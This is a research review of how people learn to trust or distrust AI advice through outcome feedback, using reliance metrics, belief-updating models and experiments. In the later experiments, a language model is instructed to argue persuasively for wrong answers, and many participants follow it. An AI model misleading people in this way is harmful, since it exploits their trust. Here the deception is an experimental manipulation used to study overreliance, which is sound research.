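# Outcome and Reliance Feedback for Calibrating Trust in AI Advice

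## What it means to rely on AI advice well

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Doctors work this way with software that reads breast scans, and lenders with software that assesses loan applications. The software is sometimes wrong, so the person has to decide each time whether to follow it. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have asked whether people get better at this when they receive feedback, such as the correct answer after each decision or a summary of how often they followed the AI and how that turned out.

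One such decision comes from an experiment that Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton ran with laypeople in 2021. A participant reads a short profile of someone sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts, with age, current charge and criminal history, and says whether the police will arrest that person again. The participant then sees a statistical model's prediction and keeps or changes the first answer. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 67% on the cases they reanalysed. Participants learned true outcomes only for the first 14 of 40 profiles, before the model's predictions began, so they could find out how hard rearrest is to predict but not when the model's prediction had led them to a wrong answer.

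A person who disagrees with the AI on a yes-or-no question ends up in one of four positions.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the AI | Wrong first answer corrected | Overreliance |
| Person overrides the AI | Underreliance | Right first answer kept |

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) used "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly the same errors as overreliance and underreliance, but with automated machinery. Overreliance and underreliance are judged after the outcome is known. Someone who follows a recommendation with a 90% chance of being right has overrelied in this sense if it turns out to be wrong, even though following it was the better choice. Calibrated reliance depends instead on the chances beforehand, and means following the AI when it is more likely to be right than the person is, and not following it otherwise. Outcome feedback shows people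 whether they overrelied or underrelied on a particular decision, but they have to infer from it when the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what a person does with the advice. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully, but trust and reliance don't always match. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people also rely on AI to save time or effort.

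In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then to reconsider after seeing an AI's verdict. For half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. People who saw the highlighting accepted 39% of the AI's right corrections, compared with 30% for those who didn't, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Average trust was nearly the same in the two groups (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire would have missed the difference in behaviour.

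### Measuring reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turned the four positions into two ratios:

Relative AI reliance = (first wrong, AI right, switched to the AI's answer) ÷ (all cases first wrong, AI right)

Relative self-reliance = (first right, AI wrong, kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases first right, AI wrong)

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect decision-maker scores 1 on each. Neither is very informative on its own, because someone who never looks at the AI's advice scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

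Both ratios leave out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If both say "rearrest" and the final answer is "rearrest", nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or just stuck to their own view. Most cases are like this. In ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, Berger and colleagues found disagreement in only about 33%, so a person who ignored the AI would still match it about two times out of three. The AI was right 77% of the time overall in those datasets, but their figures imply that it was right in only about 62% of the disagreements, which is the accuracy that matters when someone is deciding whether to switch to the AI's answer.

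*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten used an older scheme that includes cases where the person's initial answer matched the AI's. Under this scheme, someone who starts with a wrong answer and keeps it after the AI gives the same one is counted as overrelying. Papers that include these cases can therefore report very different rates of overreliance from papers that exclude them, even when people behaved the same way.

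Numerical estimates need another measure, because a person can move part of the way:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone guesses that two cities are 200 km apart, the AI answers 300 and the person settles on 240, the weight is 0.4, because they moved 40 km across a gap of 100. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes this as the most common measure of advice taking. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people tend to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. The ratio becomes erratic when the first guess is close to the advice, because it is divided by the gap between them. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore drops gaps below five units and cuts the ratios off at 0 and 1, which gives average weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human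 expert. A pooled estimate that counts wide gaps more heavily puts the human expert at 0.55, so small differences in weight between studies deserve little attention. The weight also doesn't measure the quality of the advice, since moving 40% of the way towards a terrible estimate still gives 0.4.

### A hundred disagreements

Suppose a person disagrees with the AI in 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 70, so the person's first answer is right in the other 30.

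| | AI right (70 cases) | AI wrong (30 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person switches to the AI's answer | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Person keeps the first answer | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The person gets 50 + 10 = 60 answers right. They would have gotten 70 right by always following the AI, and 100 with perfect discrimination, which means following every right recommendation and no wrong one.

This person followed 71% of the AI's right recommendations (50 of 70) and 67% of its wrong ones (20 of 30), and so hardly told them apart. Relative AI reliance is 0.71 and relative self-reliance is 0.33. The totals still look well balanced, because wrong follows and wrong rejections came to 20 each and the person followed the AI 70 times, exactly as often as it was right. Someone who followed the AI in 70 cases chosen at random could expect 58 right answers (49 from following and 9 from overriding), only two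 fewer than this person's 60.

The same thing can be expressed in two numbers using signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. Berger and colleagues count following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, then convert each rate to a position z on the normal curve. Discrimination is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where 0 means no discrimination. Bias is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is negative for people who tend to accept advice. The person in the example has a d′ of about 0.14 and a c of about −0.50.

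Real participants usually err in the other direction, by keeping their own answer too often, and many are little better at telling good advice from bad. The disease-screening rows below come from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), in which 46 people diagnosed a cold, influenza or dengue fever from symptoms, saw an AI's diagnosis and then revised their own. One of the two AI models was trained on balanced data and the other mostly on dengue cases.

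| Experiment | Gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 20% |
| Schemmer and colleagues, verdict only | 30% | 28% |
| Schemmer and colleagues, with highlighting | 39% | 31% |
| von Felten and colleagues, balanced model | 55% | 42% |
| von Felten and colleagues, dengue-heavy model | 12% | 25% |

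Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% of right answers that people kept in the verdict-only group as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. Compared with the other column, it looks more like a general reluctance to switch. With the dengue-heavy model, relative self-reliance was a respectable 0.75, yet participants gave up right answers at twice the rate at which they accepted right corrections. The gap is wider in Berger and colleagues' datasets, but reluctance still lowered accuracy there. By their pooled figures, people got about 52% of the disagreements right and would have got about 62% right if they had always accepted the advice.

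### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places

A person can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI, given that the two disagree. Then they compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers, but who knows, from everything visible in each case, how likely each answer is to be right. The comparison needs four scores:

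- R∅, the baseline: the better of always following the AI and never following it.
- R, the benchmark: the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rm, the ideal decision-maker's score when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, while still picking the best cases for it.
- B, the real person's score.

Reliance loss is (R − Rm) ÷ (R − R∅), and discrimination loss is (Rm − B) ÷ (R − R∅). The denominator is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources instead of always using the better one. Guo and colleagues measure lost payoff rather than distance from the ideal rate of following advice, because the rate hardly matters when both sources are equally poor.

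For the hundred disagreements, the answer depends on how much information a case gives about whether the AI is wrong. In the middle row below, the cases fall into two recognisable groups. The AI is right in 54 of the 60 cases in the first group and 16 of the 40 in the second.

| What each case reveals | Ideal number of follows | R | Rm (70 follows) | B | Points lost to reliance level | Points lost to poor discrimination |
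|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly when the AI is wrong | 70 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Which of the two groups it belongs to | 60 | 78 | 76 | 60 | 2 | 16 |
| Nothing | 100 | 70 | 58 | 60 | 12 | 0 (B beats Rm by luck) |

So the same record shows the right amount of reliance, slightly too much, or far too little. In the first row, the discrimination loss is 40 ÷ 30, or 1.33, which exceeds 1 because the person does worse than the baseline of always following the AI. In the last row, the person has no way to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, so the only sensible advice is to follow the AI every time.

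Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues blamed overreliance for the lack of benefit from explanations. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little; most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases. Telling participants how accurate the AI was overall would have helped them little. In another experiment, Lai and Tan's hotel-review study, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people did barely better than chance. An ideal decision-maker in that study would do hardly any better than someone who always followed the AI.

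The main estimates lean towards the first row of the table, making discrimination losses look large, because they treat each observed case as if a perfect reader could have foreseen its result. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a coarser estimate that groups similar cases. A more serious limit is that the framework covers only choices between two given answers. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's answer can be partly right, or can concern a life choice with no agreed right answer.

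### Kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback on a single case gives the person the correct answer or actual result after the decision. Experimenters can include or omit it, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) does from one experiment to the next. It is the only form of feedback that links a result to the details of a case, which makes it well suited to learning where the AI tends to fail. Each result is weak evidence, though. In the example, following the AI turns out to be wrong in 30 of 100 disagreements but is still the better choice. A person who reacts strongly to one of those failures may develop algorithm aversion, avoiding the AI even though using it would give better results.

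A running score adds up results. A score of "you 60, AI 70" gives the person a good reason to follow the AI more often, which could raise accuracy to 70, but it doesn't show which recommendations to refuse.

A reliance summary reports how often the person followed or overrode the AI and how often each choice was right. Reporting counts instead of rates can hide a problem. In the example, the counts of 20 wrong follows and 20 wrong rejections make it look as if nothing needs fixing, while the rates of 71% and 67% make the problem clear. Even with the rates, the person has to find out what distinguishes good recommendations from bad ones. All of these forms of feedback also require someone to observe the outcome, which the decision can prevent. For example, a lender who overrides the AI and refuses a loan never sees whether the borrower would have repaid.

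## How people update their trust after each outcome

Before an outcome can change how people decide, they have to notice it, credit or blame the AI for it, revise their belief about the AI's accuracy, and act on that belief the next time they get advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) models repeated decisions as a loop of this kind. A user first solves a problem alone, then sees the AI's prediction and may change the answer. The user then learns whether the answer and the prediction were right, which can raise or lower trust before the next problem.

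Updating trust after an outcome can fail at any step. People can click past the feedback without reading it. They can read that the AI was wrong and blame an unusually hard case, or take all the credit when they and the AI were both right. They can change their beliefs about the AI too little or too much, and they can decide that the AI is the better judge and still prefer their own answer.

Even someone who accurately tallies all of an AI's successes and failures can overestimate how often it is right when they disagree with it. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, the AI was less accurate in disagreements than overall. To learn its accuracy in disagreements, people would have to count only those cases, about a third of the total, so they would learn about three times more slowly.

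### Two learning rules

Two simple rules describe how a belief about the AI's accuracy could change after each outcome. In the Bayesian rule, the belief is a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible accuracy is, from 0% to 100%. Two numbers fix the shape of the curve. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, explain them as counts of imagined past successes and failures. The accuracy that the person expects is then:

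Expected accuracy = successes ÷ (successes + failures)

Each new outcome adds 1 to the count of successes or the count of failures. Suppose someone starts with a belief equivalent to having seen 8 successes and 2 failures, and so expects the AI to be right 80% of the time. A success would raise this to 9 ÷ 11, or about 82%, while a failure would lower it to 8 ÷ 11, or about 73%.

The error-correction rule does without counts and keeps only a current level of trust:

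New trust = old trust + learning rate × surprise

The surprise is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the old trust. With trust at 0.80, a success produces a surprise of 0.20 and an error produces one of −0.80. If the learning rate is 1/11, trust rises to 0.82 after a success and falls to 0.73 after an error, as it does under the Bayesian rule.

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, people adjust their expectations after each outcome in proportion to the difference between what they expected and what happened. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) uses this rule to model how people learned what music to expect after a "like" or "dislike" cue, with a learning rate that changes with the size of the surprise. *Learning to Trust* (2026) suggests that people could use similar error-driven learning to reinterpret an AI's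 stated confidence.

The two rules give different levels of trust from the second outcome onwards. A Bayesian learner whose starting belief counts as much as ten cases closes 1/11 of the gap between their trust and the outcome after the first case, but only 1/20 after the tenth, because each new case is a smaller share of everything seen so far. With a fixed learning rate, the learner closes the same fraction of the gap every time, so recent outcomes count for more than old ones. The table shows how trust changes for someone who starts at 80% and then sees eight successes and two errors.

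| Rule | Final belief if the errors come first | Final belief if the errors come last |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 80% | 80% |
| Error correction, learning rate 1/11 | 84% | 75% |
| Error correction, learning rate 0.3 | 96% | 48% |

With a learning rate of 0.3, the same record can lead a person to think the AI is almost perfect or no better than a coin toss, depending on the order of the outcomes. The Bayesian rule avoids this by assuming that the AI's accuracy never changes. But someone who suspects that the software has just been updated has good reason to give recent results more weight.

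### Why errors can move beliefs further than successes

In the worked example, an error moves the belief four times as far as a success. A Bayesian learner who expects the AI to be right also updates more after an error, because an error is more surprising, so the difference alone doesn't show an irrational dislike of machine mistakes. The size of the difference depends on what the person expected beforehand. Each starting belief in this table has the weight of ten observed cases.

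| Expected accuracy | After one success | After one error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 80% | 82% | 73% |
| 95% | 95.5% | 86% |

If the AI really is right 80% of the time, there are four small rises for every large fall, and on average they cancel out. A larger reaction to failure therefore doesn't show irrationality by itself. A fairer test is to divide each change in trust by the gap between the person's previous trust and the outcome, counting a success as 100% and an error as 0%. The rise from 80% to 82% and the fall from 80% to 73% each cover about 9% of that gap, so this learner gives successes and errors equal weight. Someone who made the same rise after a success but fell to 60% after an error would have covered 25% of the gap. That person would be overreacting to errors and could end up rejecting good advice.

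How much one error lowers a person's trust also depends on how firmly they held their earlier belief. If their 80% estimate of the AI's accuracy rests on 80 successes and 20 failures, one more error lowers it only to 79%, but if it rests on 4 successes and 1 failure, the same error lowers it to 67%. So a newcomer who loses a lot of confidence after one mistake may be reasoning well from a weakly held starting belief.

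Some evidence suggests that expectations matter in this way. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, Cooper, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked a large online sample to detect deepfakes (fake images or recordings made with AI). Some participants saw an AI's advice while they were deciding, and others saw it only after making a first judgment. The advice improved detection, and its timing did not affect performance. Using a computational model, Cooper and colleagues found that people's willingness to agree with the AI depended on a changing level of trust, which reflected how capable they expected the AI to be.

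If expectations matter, people with different expectations should react differently to an identical record. With a learning rate of 1/11, an error lowers trust by about 8 points for someone who expected 90% accuracy and by about 5 points for someone who expected 50%. A model based on raw outcomes alone would predict the same drop for everyone. Both learning rules predict different drops, so the deepfake result doesn't favour one over the other.

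### How far beliefs move in practice

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju compared people directly with the Bayesian rule. They had 240 US adults do three tasks with the same simulated AI assistant, which was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning a day trip and 90% at answering questions about pictures. For each of the ten questions in a task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and their own answer if they had given one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. Because participants saw the AI's answer even when they hadn't used it, their choices couldn't cause verification bias.

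The comparison requires knowing how firmly each person held their starting belief. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and if it turned out to be wrong. Under the Bayesian rule, the gap between the two replies equals 1 ÷ (number of imagined cases + 1). Someone who replies 82% and 73% has a gap of 9 points, which implies a starting belief equivalent to about ten imagined cases.

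On average, people's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the Bayesian rule implied. The estimated slope was 0.52, where 1 would be a full Bayesian response. With looser rules about which replies to accept, the estimates ranged from 0.47 to 0.49.

This benchmark depends on people's forecasts of how they would react. A slope of 0.52 means that participants updated roughly half as much as they had predicted. Someone who overestimates how much a single result will sway them looks too cautious on this measure, even if their actual reaction is sensible. Some forecasts also made no sense, such as expecting a success to lower the AI's accuracy, and the strictest analysis kept only 3,430 updates from the 7,200 trials.

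Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When someone's belief at the end of a task was 10 points higher, their starting belief in the next task was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because a rational user would start each task afresh. That standard seems too strict for real assistants, since a system that does one task well may be more likely to do another well. In this experiment, though, good results in one task were no reason to expect them in the next, so participants were wrongly judging the whole system by its results on a single task.

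### Beliefs that don't move at all

An average update of half the Bayesian response could mean that people move half as far as they should every time, or that they respond fully about half the time and otherwise not at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same 7,200 trials to separate these possibilities. They found that 67.3% of belief reports didn't change after feedback, and only 23.6% changed by 5 points or more. The estimated slope rose as they removed unchanged reports.

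| Belief reports included | Slope (1 = full Bayesian response) |
|---|---|
| All ten-trial sequences that could be compared with the Bayesian rule | 0.49 |
| Excluding sequences best described as flat | 0.68 |
| Only sequences with at least two changes | 0.72 |
| Only the individual reports that changed | 0.95 |

The last row includes only the reports that changed, which pushes the slope up almost automatically, so it doesn't show that people are good Bayesians whenever they pay attention. For example, someone whose belief changes at half the proper speed, but who moves the slider only once the difference has built up, would produce a few large changes that look like full responses. Biswas and colleagues therefore present the 0.95 as a description of the data, not an estimate of how people learn.

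People were more likely to change their report when the outcome surprised them. For someone who expected 80% accuracy, the estimates imply that the odds of any change were about 2.2 times as high after an error as after a success. Among the 2,352 reports that changed, the size of the change corresponded to a learning rate of about 0.19.

Rounding could explain part of this pattern. A Bayesian who moves from 80% to 82% after a success, but answers only in multiples of five, would report 80% again. After an error, the same person would report 75%. The slider would stay still after successes even though the person was learning from each one.

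Rounding can't explain everyone's reports, however. Some participants never changed a report after feedback in any of the 30 trials. They began about as far from the AI's true accuracy as the other participants (29.5 points off, compared with 30.5) and received equally surprising feedback. By the end of a task, they were still 29.5 points off, while the others were 21.1 points off. A Bayesian who started at 80%, with a prior belief given the weight of ten cases, and then saw the AI get 3 of 10 grammar questions right would finish at 55%. Ordinary rounding wouldn't hide a 25-point fall. These participants either didn't learn or didn't bother to report what they had learned, and we can't tell which from the data.

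Biswas and colleagues also fitted 18 rules to each person's ten reports in each task. A rule under which the belief never changes fitted best in 233 of 656 sequences, or 35.5%. An error-correction rule with separate learning rates for good and bad news came second, fitting best in 26.1%. The method often picks the wrong rule, so this is weak evidence that about a quarter of people treat errors and successes differently. When the researchers ran the same comparison on data simulated from a known rule, it identified the no-change rule correctly 60% of the time and the good-and-bad-news rule 40% of the time. For several variants of the Bayesian rule, the figure was between 4% and 16%. Ten outcomes are too few to say with any confidence how a particular person learns.

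### Beliefs that move without changing reliance

A person can also revise a belief but keep using the AI as before. Biswas and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the belief doesn't change, because the two problems call for different remedies. Someone whose belief hasn't changed may need the evidence in a clearer form, such as a running total, while someone whose belief has changed may need help working out what it means for the next decision.

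The reanalysis provides much more evidence about beliefs than about reliance. Participants changed their reported beliefs about equally often after using the AI (30% of trials) and after answering themselves (33%). These figures don't show whether their next choice followed the new belief.

The first paper's analysis comes closer because it used each person's latest belief to predict their next choice. Among people with the same self-confidence, those whose belief about the AI was 10 points higher had about 21% higher odds of letting it answer. Self-confidence 10 points higher was associated with about 14% lower odds among people with the same belief about the AI. These are correlations, but they suggest that a single outcome has only a small effect on behaviour. If someone uses the AI 60% of the time and an error lowers their belief from 80% to 73%, the estimates imply that they will then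 use it about 57% of the time. A change that small would be hard to detect in ten trials.

People are sometimes right to keep following the AI after it makes an error. Suppose the person in the worked example would get 60% of the questions right alone. After one error, they expect the AI to be right 73% of the time, so they should keep following it. Their estimate would fall below 60% only after four errors in a row, when it would reach 57%, and they should then switch to their own answers. A researcher who counted every unchanged choice after an error as a failure to learn would misclassify three correct decisions.

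### Predicting the next decision

Earlier work inferred trust from people's behavior, without asking them to report their beliefs. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) studied 245 online workers who judged from short profiles whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw 20 profiles with an AI's recommendation, which was right for 15 of them, and learned the result immediately after each decision. Participants earned 10 points for each right answer and lost either 5 or 20 points for each wrong one, depending on their group.

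Li and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person is in one of a few unobserved states and moves between them with certain probabilities. Three states fitted the data best, and the researchers labelled them low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each state accepted the AI's recommendation. The chances of changing state and of accepting the next recommendation could both depend on the current profile and the previous outcome. The model distinguished four outcomes, based on whether the person accepted the recommendation and whether it was right.

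They compared this model with five others, testing on participants whose data hadn't been used for fitting. Three were general-purpose prediction methods that used the previous outcome but did not model trust. The fourth was a cost-benefit model, in which people estimate the AI's accuracy from its past results and choose the option with the greater expected benefit. The last was a more elaborate version of the error-correction rule that moves trust part of the way towards both the latest experience and a running average of past trust.

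The hidden Markov model best predicted both individual decisions and how often people accepted a recommendation after each of the four kinds of outcome. The error-correction model was significantly worse at predicting what a particular person would do, but it sometimes did equally well at predicting what share of the group would accept the AI's advice on a given trial. A smooth updating formula like this one may therefore be good enough for forecasting average reliance.

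Li and colleagues then removed parts of their model to see which ones mattered. Predictions got clearly worse when they removed the previous outcome's effect on trust, and also when they removed its direct effect on the next decision. Removing the details of the profile worsened them less. An outcome thus seems to influence the next choice partly through trust and partly directly. For instance, a person who has just lost points by following the AI might reject its next recommendation without trusting the AI any less in the long run.

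The effect of an outcome on trust also depended on what the person had done. The table shows how much the chance of dropping to a lower trust state rose when the AI's recommendation was wrong instead of right.

| Starting state | Person had accepted the recommendation | Person had rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | 14.9 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |
| Medium trust | 11.5 percentage points | 9.0 percentage points |

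People in the high-trust state lost trust when they followed a wrong recommendation, but hardly any when they had overridden one. Under the Bayesian rule, both errors would lower trust equally, because an error is equally strong evidence about the AI's accuracy whether or not the person acted on it. People may find it easier to forgive or overlook an error that loses them no points. The size of the penalty made little difference. With 20 points at stake instead of 5, people were 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points more likely to stay in the same trust state.

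One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the three states represent trust. People in the low-trust state who followed a recommendation were 23 percentage points less likely to move to medium trust if it proved right than if it proved wrong. This estimate may rest on few cases, because people in that state followed the AI least often. The states may also reflect something other than trust, such as a habit of alternating between accepting and rejecting recommendations. Li and colleagues never asked participants how much they trusted the AI.

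Their participants also gave no answer of their own before seeing the recommendation. "Accepting" the AI therefore includes all the cases in which a person would have reached the same answer alone, and the model succeeds at predicting when people will agree with the AI. A person could become very predictable without getting better at telling the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones.

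## Experiments that give or withhold outcome feedback

Li and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues both gave every participant the result after every decision, so their data show how people reacted to feedback but not how they would have behaved without it. Trust can also change over a session for other reasons, such as boredom or familiarity with the task. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, for example, participants got immediate feedback on their performance, and trust in an automated aid fell in both groups without following changes in the aid's reliability. Without a comparison group that got no feedback, it's hard to say whether the feedback caused the fall.

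To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers have to give it to some people and withhold it from others, ideally at random, but they rarely do this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decision making, only 6 of which offered outcome feedback.

Two sets of experiments, with several hundred people each, compare giving outcome feedback with withholding it. One varies how good the AI is and tests whether people notice. The other gives everyone the same fairly good AI and tests whether feedback helps them use it.

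### Five conversations with an assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. They ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing any data.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size is smoother. The researchers chose hard questions, and participants got about half right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and answered each one again. They had up to five minutes per conversation but took just over one on average.

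The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. It argued for the right answer in all four, two or none of them, depending on the group. In every group, it agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the assistant always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

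In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, 128 students followed the same procedure without seeing any correct answers. The table shows how many switched on the fifth question.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback (Experiment 1) | Without feedback (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
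| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students found an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as convincing as one that had been right four times in a row. With feedback, the two differed by 34 percentage points, but neither the fall from 95% to 80% nor the fall from 80% to 61% was statistically significant. Experiment 1 therefore shows that students given feedback could tell an assistant that was always right from one that was always wrong, but it is weak evidence that they could make finer distinctions.

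Students without feedback resisted some of the false arguments when they heard them. During the first four conversations, they switched in 83% of disagreements with the always-right assistant and 53% of disagreements with the always-wrong one. Afterwards, they rated the always-right assistant as making fewer errors. But none of this affected what they did on the fifth question. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations that gave no explicit feedback, also found no learning over time in the aggregate.

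### Following an assistant that has been wrong four times

On the earlier questions, where students felt confident, the share who switched to the always-wrong assistant's answer fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. On the fifth question, 61% followed the assistant, even though they had just seen it fail four times. However, each student felt very unsure about that question, with an average confidence of 21%, and people who are nearly guessing sometimes change their answer just because someone asks them again. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance as (1 − confidence) ÷ 2, or about 40% here, so the assistant's own influence was closer to 20 points than to 61.

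Some of those who switched may also have been reasoning well. The Bayesian learner described earlier, who began by expecting 80% accuracy, would still expect 57% after four errors in a row, which is better than a coin toss for someone who has no idea of the answer. Four outcomes aren't much evidence against a firm belief that chatbots are good at physics.

That can't be the full explanation, because students' stated opinions of the assistant had fallen a long way. On average they rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one. At least some of them therefore seem to have thought poorly of the assistant and followed it anyway. They also couldn't tell why it kept failing, and rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The reason matters because an adviser who makes honest mistakes may still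 be right next time, whereas if an adviser always lies, the best response on a two-option question is to pick the other answer.

### Assigning feedback at random

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so the students in one may have differed from those in the other. Experiment 3 avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also randomly assigned them to an assistant that had always been right or always wrong, and to a conversation or a "static hint", a single message that gave an answer without reasons.

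The researchers also changed the fifth question to the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer on this question, so every switch was overreliance.

| Form of advice | Earlier record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
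| Static hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Static hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

In the conversations, the assistant's record again mattered only when students got feedback. Students with feedback were three times as likely to follow the assistant with the good record as the one with the bad record. Those without feedback followed the assistant with the bad record slightly more often, though that difference could easily be chance.

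Averaged over the two conversation groups, reliance hardly changed, at 44% with feedback and 43% without. But feedback lowered overreliance on the assistant with the bad record by 27 percentage points and raised overreliance on the one with the good record by 29. The increase is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. Students who had watched the assistant succeed four times were more willing to give up a correct answer on its advice.

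Switching was a sensible choice. The assistant had just been right four times out of four, and on these questions people were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. Switching was wrong here only because the researchers had picked a question that the student had right and told the assistant to argue against it, so it would be harsh to call this a failure of feedback. Still, the result shows that students had learned how far to trust each assistant, which is different from discrimination.

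Comparing conversation with static hints helps to explain how feedback worked. Conversation was much more persuasive, at 42% against 17%. The assistant's record also seems to matter more in conversation when measured in percentage points, with a gap of 46 points between the good and bad assistants, compared with 19 for hints. But Jones and colleagues had planned to compare odds. A good record multiplied the odds of switching by roughly 8 in conversation and 5 for hints, and they found no significant difference between the two. They conclude that students may simply have learned how reliable a clue the assistant's answer was, as they might with a barometer, while conversation added a separate persuasive effect. With about 50 students in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Changes in confidence, a secondary measure, did suggest that the record mattered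 more in conversation, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

### Whether trust starts high and only falls

Jones and colleagues concluded that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained". They had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the assistant once it had proved reliable. The first two experiments fit their conclusion well. Without feedback, about 89% of students switched regardless of the assistant's record, and a perfect record with feedback raised the figure only to 95%.

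But reliance that starts near 90% has little room to rise. In Experiment 3, where students felt sure of their answers, they switched far more often after a good record with feedback (67%) than after the same record without it (38%), which looks like a gain in trust. Experiment 4 tested for such a gain directly, with mixed results. When the AI disagreed with participants, 83% switched in the first conversation, before it had any record, and 90% switched in the final conversation, after a perfect record. This difference was not significant. The comparison was slightly unfair because, by design, the AI argued for the truth in about three quarters of those first conversations but in only half of the final ones. When Jones and colleagues used a baseline of first conversations with the same mix of true and false answers as the final ones, switching rose significantly, from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041),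 but with another baseline the rise was only marginally significant. It seems safest to say that people start out trusting the AI, and that evidence of its success can still increase their reliance where they would otherwise hesitate.

Experiment 4 was designed mainly to compare AI advisers with human ones. Jones and colleagues recruited US adults online, paired some of them, and told one person in each pair which answer to argue for. Other participants talked to GPT-5. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and the adviser had been right either always or half the time. The researchers analysed 263 final decisions.

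| Adviser | Switched on the final question after a perfect record | Switched after a half-right record |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

A good record helped the AI a great deal but hardly helped the human advisers. One possible reason is that people expect a machine to keep behaving as it has so far. Another is that the human advisers argued badly even when they had the right answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended the right answer, compared with 5% for the AI. A participant who sees that an adviser was right for bad reasons has little cause to trust them next time. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Assignment wasn't perfectly random, because people who found no partner within three minutes went to the AI group, but excluding them didn't change the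 result.

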